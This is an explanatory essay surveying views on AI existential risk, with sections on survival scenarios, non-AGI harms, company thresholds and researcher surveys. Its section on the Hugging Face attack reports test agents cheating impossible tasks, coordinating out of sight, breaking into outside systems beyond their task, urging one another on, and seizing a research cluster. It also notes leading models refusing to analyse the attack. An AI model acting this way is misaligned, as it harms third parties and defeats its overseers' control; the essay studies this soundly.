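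Gary Marcus's position has been fairly stable. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign the one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost human lives and called the industry's self-regulation insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). A person can therefore reject forecasts of extinction and still want much stricter rules.

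Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept every premise. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, notes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is dismissive. It treats this disagreement as a sign of an immature field and recommends judging the arguments rather than counting experts. That is fair advice, but the field's immaturity also makes confident predictions of doom less trustworthy.

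| | Can people build human-level AI? | Is takeover credible? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | No | No | Nobody can model human intelligence |
| Denning | No | Less than harm from lesser machines | Machines lack human tacit knowledge |
| LeCun | Yes | No | Engineers can keep AI under control |
| Jordan | Doesn't call superintelligence absurd | No | The steps to superintelligence aren't credible |
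| Marcus | Yes, eventually | Not now or soon | Nobody has explained how machines would kill everyone |
| Hinton | Yes | Yes | Accepts that AI may escape control |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows how to give AI safe aims |

Someone could accept every premise and still want to build the machines, tolerating some risk of a takeover because they think AI would remove more danger than it added. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would protect humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change.

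### Whether talk of doom is marketing

Some critics don't fit in the table, because they think the debate itself serves the companies that build AI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI is a vague term whose definitions mainly suit the people promoting it. They see the hope of endless abundance and the fear of a murderous machine as two versions of the same myth, which they think draws attention away from what companies are doing now. They cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

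In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a similar case about the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. He complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real way to answer its claims is to challenge "the framing" rather than argue about probabilities.

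Other critics describe how the companies might profit from warnings about AI. Marcus says that investors put in billions more whenever somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. Jordan suggests that a publicly traded company could excuse a missed target by telling shareholders that it was busy saving humanity. Marx's essay for the news site Zeteo, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, warns readers not to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading.

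LeCun agrees that executives exaggerate. TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* quotes his advice not to listen to chief executives, because they have an interest in stressing the power of what they sell. But he told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both remarks can be true, since a company may gain by exaggerating its product's power but lose by saying the product could kill people.

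Marketing is also a poor explanation of some of the warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Marcus, who thinks the warnings have made the companies richer, still believes that many insiders mean them. According to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for either side, because companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk to investors.

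Developers have motives to deny the danger as well. Yampolskiy compares them with tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Someone whose salary and stock options depend on building AI without interference may find it hard to accept that AI needs outside control. A company can gain by exaggerating the danger or by playing it down, so its interests are not evidence of how large the danger is. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* is sceptical of the probabilities but also considers "they're just trying to scare us" too easy an answer.

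A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but the check may still support the claim. For example, fires are a real danger even though firms that sell smoke alarms profit when people fear them.

The objection is stronger against testimony than against the five premises, which a reader can examine without taking anyone's word for them. If the only reason to accept Hubinger's 10% is that he works at Anthropic, then his employer's interests and his lack of expertise in war or politics both matter.

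Ball's complaint about framing is also an objection to the premise that people *will* build superhuman AI. He says that the industry presents technical progress as if it were a law of nature. If he is right that it isn't one, the premise is less secure than it sounds, because governments could forbid superhuman AI and companies could decline to build it. In 2023 Marcus put this point to the companies' leaders, some of whom had signed the statement on extinction, by asking why they were working on AI at all if they really believed in the danger.

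### What a permanent barrier would add

*AI Survival Stories* compares the ways out of the argument by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment:** such AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
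- **Oversight:** such AI exists and has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

These match the first four premises of the takeover argument in order. Humanity needs only one of them to hold, so the chance of destruction is the chance that they all fail:

*P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)*

Here *t* is the probability of a technical plateau, *c* is the probability of a ban if there is no plateau, *a* is the probability of alignment if there is neither a plateau nor a ban, and *o* is the probability that oversight works if the other three fail. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 1 in 10,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story, but by a factor of 6,561 for the risk of destruction.

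In this formula, a technical barrier has the same weight as any other layer. If someone gives each story a 50% probability, raising the probability of a technical barrier to 90% cuts the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, as does raising the probability of alignment to 90% instead. A certain barrier would reduce the risk to zero, as would a ban or a method of alignment that was certain to work.

A permanent barrier has practical advantages that the formula leaves out. It would require almost nothing of people, while a ban would require rival governments and companies to jointly give up something valuable. It also couldn't weaken over time, whereas oversight has to keep succeeding. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be 63%.

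Each story also leads to different advice. People who expect a technical plateau can concentrate on less dramatic harms. Those who rely on oversight should fund tools that detect and disable rogue systems. For those who hope for a ban, preventing every small accident could make one less likely, because Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might be what persuades governments to act.

The paper's estimates show that a reassuring figure can still be far from certain. If there is an 80% chance that either a scientific barrier or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, there is still a 20% chance that someone builds it. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, alignment or oversight would have to succeed in more than 75% of those cases. LeCun might accept that figure, given his confidence in engineers, but someone who considers AI companies reckless and relies on the barrier alone cannot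 accept it.

Cappelen and colleagues say that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who usually criticise stories of destruction without explaining how humanity will survive. This is useful, but it doesn't change the calculation, and Vermeer could call these probabilities prophecies too. The long period also matters, because doubts about whether larger language models will reach human level apply to the next few decades and help little in estimating what people could build in 3,000 years.

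The four stories also leave out Marcus's objection that a hostile superintelligence might try to destroy humanity and fail. Cappelen and colleagues think this would take incredible luck, repeated many times. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance puts the risk at 6.25%. Adding such a failure as a fifth layer, also at 50%, would lower that to about 3.1%.

Landgrebe and Smith's barrier is also narrower than a technical plateau. They claim that no machine can do the full range of human cognitive work. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau as a barrier to any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, including AI in the hands of terrorists. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI doesn't have to be human-level to be that dangerous. Someone who is certain that human-level AI is impossible might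 still see a 30% chance that narrower systems will become powerful enough to destroy humanity. That person would put the probability of a technical plateau at 70%. With 50% for each of the other three stories, the risk of destruction is 3.75%, which is lower than 6.25% but not zero.

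## Dangers that do not require human-level AI

Even if nobody can build human-level AI, machines that outdo people at only a few things can cause harm, and some harms require much less ability than others.

| Danger | What machines have to do | Does it require human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and disinformation | Match faces, combine data, write plausible text | No |
| Misuse in cyberattacks and biology | Give a person expert help in one field | No |
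| Unauthorised action by AI agents | Work for days without supervision in one field | No |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Do most work better or more cheaply than people | Only in its extreme form |

### Surveillance and disinformation

A camera system can track people through a city just by matching faces and recording times and places. The police can use it against protesters even though it doesn't understand what a protest is. A program can also write a thousand versions of a false story about a politician. Voters may believe them even if Searle is right that the program understands none of them.

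AI can also work out secrets from data that anyone can buy or look up. For example, a sailor's running routes and holiday photographs might reveal where a submarine is based. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, found that 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information in this way. Only 6% ranked such inference among the top three threats to national security.

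The TechCentral.ie columnist who denies that AI has a mind still blames it for lost jobs, wasted resources and the concentration of wealth. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that such harms could eventually add up to an existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes her scenario as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights that gradually weakens society until it collapses. For instance, a public that no longer trusts the news would cope worse with an attack on its banks. The evidence is much better for the separate harms than for the collapse, which depends on how they would interact.

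Some arguments that human-level AI can't be built are also reasons to expect more accidents. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines fail when conditions change, a face-matching system may pick out the wrong person when police start using it in a new city. The danger then comes from officers trusting the system too much.

### Help for attackers

A person who misuses AI supplies the aim and much of the judgement, so the AI only needs the skills that the person lacks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three concerns. Of the 42 experts who answered its questions on cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term, although most also expected large gains for defenders.

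The best experimental evidence suggests that AI has helped beginners in biology less than many people feared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

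Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but did not have written procedures or anyone to teach them the techniques. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

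The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no statistically significant difference on any single task.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results of all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

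The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to explain in words. This partly supports Denning's emphasis on tacit knowledge. However, more than half of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

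The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes, or about models released since the summer of 2025. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be a further obstacle for an attacker. Of the 25 specialists who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's questions on chemical and biological weapons, 70% expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapon development meaningfully within three years. They may be right, but the trial is a reason to treat such forecasts cautiously, because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the proportion that did.

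### The Hugging Face attack

The incident that LeCun called "totally preventable" began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of comparable scale, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

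Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

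Some of the test's tasks were impossible because of mistakes in its design. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the codes that counted as correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

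The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained credentials for some of them. According to an account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

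These agents did not need to be human-level AI to do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could help break into computers even though Kirgis and colleagues found that it had poor research judgement.

Even simple software can escape and cause damage. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a graduate student released in 1988 and which disabled thousands of computers. The worm followed a procedure its author had written, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own targets and methods. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation.

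LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway. When one agent paused over whether its next step was authorised, another replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

His claim that better precautions would have prevented the attack is more convincing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the activity. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed several warning signs.

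The attack is evidence for two premises of the takeover argument: that AI may pursue aims nobody intended, and that people may fail to stop it. In a small example of instrumental convergence, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could take over permanently. The agents' aims came from a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they were trying to gain lasting control over people. They also got in one another's way and adopted one another's goals too readily. A permanent takeover would have to survive people's attempts to reverse it. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. Other agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but staff began shutting down the test once a security alert exposed them.

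Nobody knows how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to examine that question after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site, relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to read the records, and did not cover events after 13 July, so their conclusions about motive are less certain than the basic facts of the attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

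### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any machine attacking them. They say economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Another reason is that companies and governments need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income pays for labour.

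That need could shrink as machines improve:

1. Companies that replace staff with cheaper AI outcompete those that don't.
2. People earn less and buy less, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their tax from AI profits and less from citizens, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Governments also use AI for policing and surveillance, which makes protest less effective and removes human officers who might refuse an order.
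5. Companies spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising that speed up the process.

In the worst case, people could lose access even to land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an existential catastrophe even if every AI system had done what its owner asked.

The argument requires "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", but not a sudden leap in ability or a machine that seeks power. This is close to human-level AI, although many specialised systems could together fill those functions without any one of them being general.

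If Landgrebe and Smith are right, some work will always need a person who can cope with unfamiliar situations. The people doing that work could refuse to continue, so it would be hard for humanity to lose all its influence. But everyone else could still lose most of their influence. If an economy needed only one adult in twenty, a strike by the other nineteen would have little effect.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can therefore pay less attention to them. Since this did not require AI, a milder loss of influence is possible whether or not anyone can build human-level AI. Its severity would depend on how much work machines took over.

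Jedlička objects that both this argument and Kasirzadeh's describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Both arguments include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as people organising against a technology that threatens them. He expects conflict to start before machines can replace most people, because people act on what they expect to happen, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

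Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think competition would defeat it. A country that kept AI out of its factories and army, for example, might fall behind a rival that did not. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unnoticed decline seem less likely, but it's still unclear who would win the conflict. A government with AI-powered policing might win it quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

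Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect AI to change society gradually, but they think this gives people time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which had to be turned into tools such as code editors before ordinary people could build simple apps with them. A model may therefore learn a skill years before many companies reorganise their work around it. In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability would have sudden effects on society.

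They also separate capability from power. A program might be able to run a company's finances well, but it can't move money until somebody gives it access to the accounts. They predict that control will remain "primarily" with people and organisations, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For catastrophic risks, they mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm.

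This view does not depend on human-level AI being impossible. The essay calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which is different from saying that human-level AI cannot be built. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards something very like AGI, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that could do much of what people do. If that reading is correct, the disagreement with those who fear a takeover is mostly about speed and control.

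The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the claim about control, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them. The company's response fits the recommendation of resilience better. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect and reconstruct the intrusion. But Hugging Face had to use a different model for the reconstruction, because safety restrictions stopped leading models from analysing the attack.

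Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether companies will keep people in charge when that costs money. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose business to firms without it. Each side could be right about some industries. For example, regulators can require a surgeon to approve every operation, while an online advertiser may face no such rule. How much influence people keep could therefore depend on the law.

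### Thresholds in company policies and laws

Some existing rules for AI don't depend on whether human-level AI is possible. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, sets thresholds for particular capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI has committed to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts thought the July attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached this level.

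The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

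A supporter of Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of these rules, since none of them mentions human-level intelligence, but each has a practical weakness. Developers can easily measure computing power, but better methods may produce an equally dangerous model with less of it. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance but would miss a dangerous model built by one of them. Capability thresholds target the danger most directly, but they require testing for the capability, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

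## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can measure how many AI researchers think human-level AI is impossible and whether those researchers worry less about AI risk than others do, but they can't settle who is right about whether it is possible. Most surveys cover when AGI will arrive, whether current methods will produce it, or how likely a catastrophe is, rather than directly addressing whether AGI can be built. Readers sometimes mistake the answers for opinions on that question.

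### How many answer "never"

Gates (2022) interviewed 97 AI researchers by video in February and March 2022. All but five were chosen at random from people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, the year before. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that humanity would eventually achieve advanced AI, which the study loosely called AGI, and 22% said it never would. Of those who expected AGI, about a third mentioned the next 50 years, 40% mentioned 50 to 200 years, and 18% thought it would take longer.

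The most common reason the 22% gave was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. This is a good reason to doubt the methods of 2022, but it doesn't show that every other method will fail. The share who believed in a permanent barrier of the kind Landgrebe and Smith describe may therefore have been well below 22%.

A more recent figure is much lower. In an October 2026 poll from the news site Cybernews, 3.9% of 103 researchers, or four people, thought nobody could achieve AGI. Even if the 103 were a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 10%. Playtech reports that 54 of the respondents (52.4%) thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. At most four of them can also have said AGI was impossible, so at least 50, nearly half the sample, thought it needed a breakthrough but didn't rule it out.

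The same distinction applies to the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants and accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun, who thinks that only other kinds of machine will reach human level. A respondent who agreed with him would have been among the 76%.

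Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, when people *should* build AGI. Seven percent chose "We should never build AGI". They may well have thought that building it was possible, since there is little point in opposing something that can't happen.

The share answering "never" was 22% in the earlier study and 4% in the later one, less than five years apart. These figures don't measure a trend, because one study used long conversations and a loose definition, while the other used an online questionnaire and a precise one. Some decline would still be unsurprising, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two studies. Both studies also sampled people who publish on AI. Many defenders of the impossibility view work in other fields, such as van Rooij in cognitive science and Smith in philosophy, and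 a survey of those fields might find more support for it.

### Dates and probabilities

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

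Researchers had to estimate when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were:

| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

This standard is stricter than matching a well-educated adult, so someone could think that AGI already exists and still answer 2042. The dates are also midpoints of a very wide range. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Neither figure shows how many participants thought such machines would never be built, because a few extreme answers hardly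 change a median.

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

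The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. One likely reason is that people prefer round numbers. If 51 people answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if one person switches from 5% to 10%. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its 2024 question, 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or more.

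The researchers were estimating the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Portfolio adds that the people who ran the survey urge caution, because nobody knows how accurate experts are about a risk without precedent.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts also asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The median date was 2098, compared with 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This 56-year gap is hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to take over every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people think of typing and arithmetic when asked about tasks, but of nurses and plumbers when asked about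 occupations. It would be a mistake to quote either date as *the* view of AI researchers.

The estimates of catastrophe also depend on the wording, though less so. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the 2023 survey as finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the phrasing, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. A different question asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, and mentioned extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. On that question, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%.

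Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argues that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

The 38% is only a partial answer to him. That question covered benefits as well as harms, and many researchers still gave the worst outcomes a substantial probability. But it also mentioned extinction, and someone who had never considered that possibility might hesitate to write zero.

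Dietterich's refusal points to a different problem. If sceptics often decline to take part, those who remain will be more worried than the field as a whole. Only about 10% of the people invited in 2024 responded, so this could matter a great deal. For example, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. If another 1,489 had refused for Dietterich's reasons, and all of them would have given less than 10%, including them would cut the share from 51% to about 25%, which is much lower but still a sizeable group.

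The researcher who has led all four surveys replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have made it seem less robust and credible than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. But Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. The heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does.

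Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. People who attend an evening event on existential risk from AI are presumably more worried about it than most. The altered wording and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

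Answers about policy depend just as much on the question asked. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) is probably describing the same poll when it reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may have become more cautious after the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of 2026. But Cybernews questioned fewer than a tenth as many people as AI Impacts and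 asked something different, so the two surveys can't show how much opinion changed.

### Three per cent and fifty per cent

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and believe theirs is the largest survey of the field so far. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% prioritized existential risk. Yet half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or more.

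The two results look contradictory, and some people have used the first to dismiss the second. Karanam, a member of the University College London team that ran the survey, answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not".

But the survey asked each researcher for only one worry, and the answers covered so many subjects that none was common. Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The 3.4% for existential risk doesn't show that researchers were unconcerned about it, just as the 7.1% for jobs doesn't show that they were unconcerned about unemployment. Some worries close to existential risk were also counted separately, including alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment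 (1.0%).

A researcher can think a disaster is possible without it being her main worry. Suppose she gives extinction a 5% chance at some unspecified time in the future and knows that criminals already use AI to imitate people's voices. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well say fraud. Now imagine 100 researchers, 50 of whom give extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. If three of those 50 name it as their main worry, both survey results are true of the group.

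These 47 people were answering a question about what worried them, and people often worry most about what they see every day. Their priorities may still be wrong, since one could argue that a 5% chance of losing everyone is worse than any amount of fraud.

The same pattern appears within single surveys, so differences between samples can't be the whole explanation. AI Impacts asked its 2024 respondents how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserved. Of those respondents, 83% said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. In the Cybernews poll, more than four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. But when asked for the main danger of the next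 ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic upheaval and weaker institutions. Both ranked ahead of AI systems that pursue aims people didn't intend.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so the result is not necessarily more alarming than those of the AI Impacts surveys, even though it sounds far worse.

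O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities of catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. That is a reasonable criticism of any headline median, but asking for a single worry also leaves out a person's second and third. O'Donovan and colleagues also recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The 3% figure can't support this by itself, because it shows what researchers mention first, not how likely or how bad they think anything else would be.

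### Whether belief in AGI predicts concern

The usual argument about AI takeover depends first on AGI being possible, so people who think it impossible should be less worried. Gates's interviews are consistent with this. Interviewees heard two arguments, one about unintended aims and one about instrumental convergence, including an AI's incentive to avoid being switched off. Those who found either argument valid tended to think AGI would happen.

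The connection was weaker in the other direction. People who expected AGI were more likely than others to accept the arguments, but many didn't accept them. This is consistent with feasibility being necessary for the danger but not sufficient. Interviewees who rejected the arguments often said that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, that they would test systems before using them, or that people or other AI systems would monitor them. Like LeCun, they doubted the premises about aims and control, which someone can do while still expecting human-level AI.

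Field found a similar division among his 111 experts, for whom he defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Their opinions formed two clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** These experts tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** These experts tended to think that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

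Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible. People don't usually want something soon if they think it can't exist, so this cluster is not made up of people who think AGI can never be built. Its members mostly expect a machine that people can control.

The clusters are tendencies, and many experts held a mixture of views. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both, assuming that everyone answered both questions. The two views are consistent, just as an engineer may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

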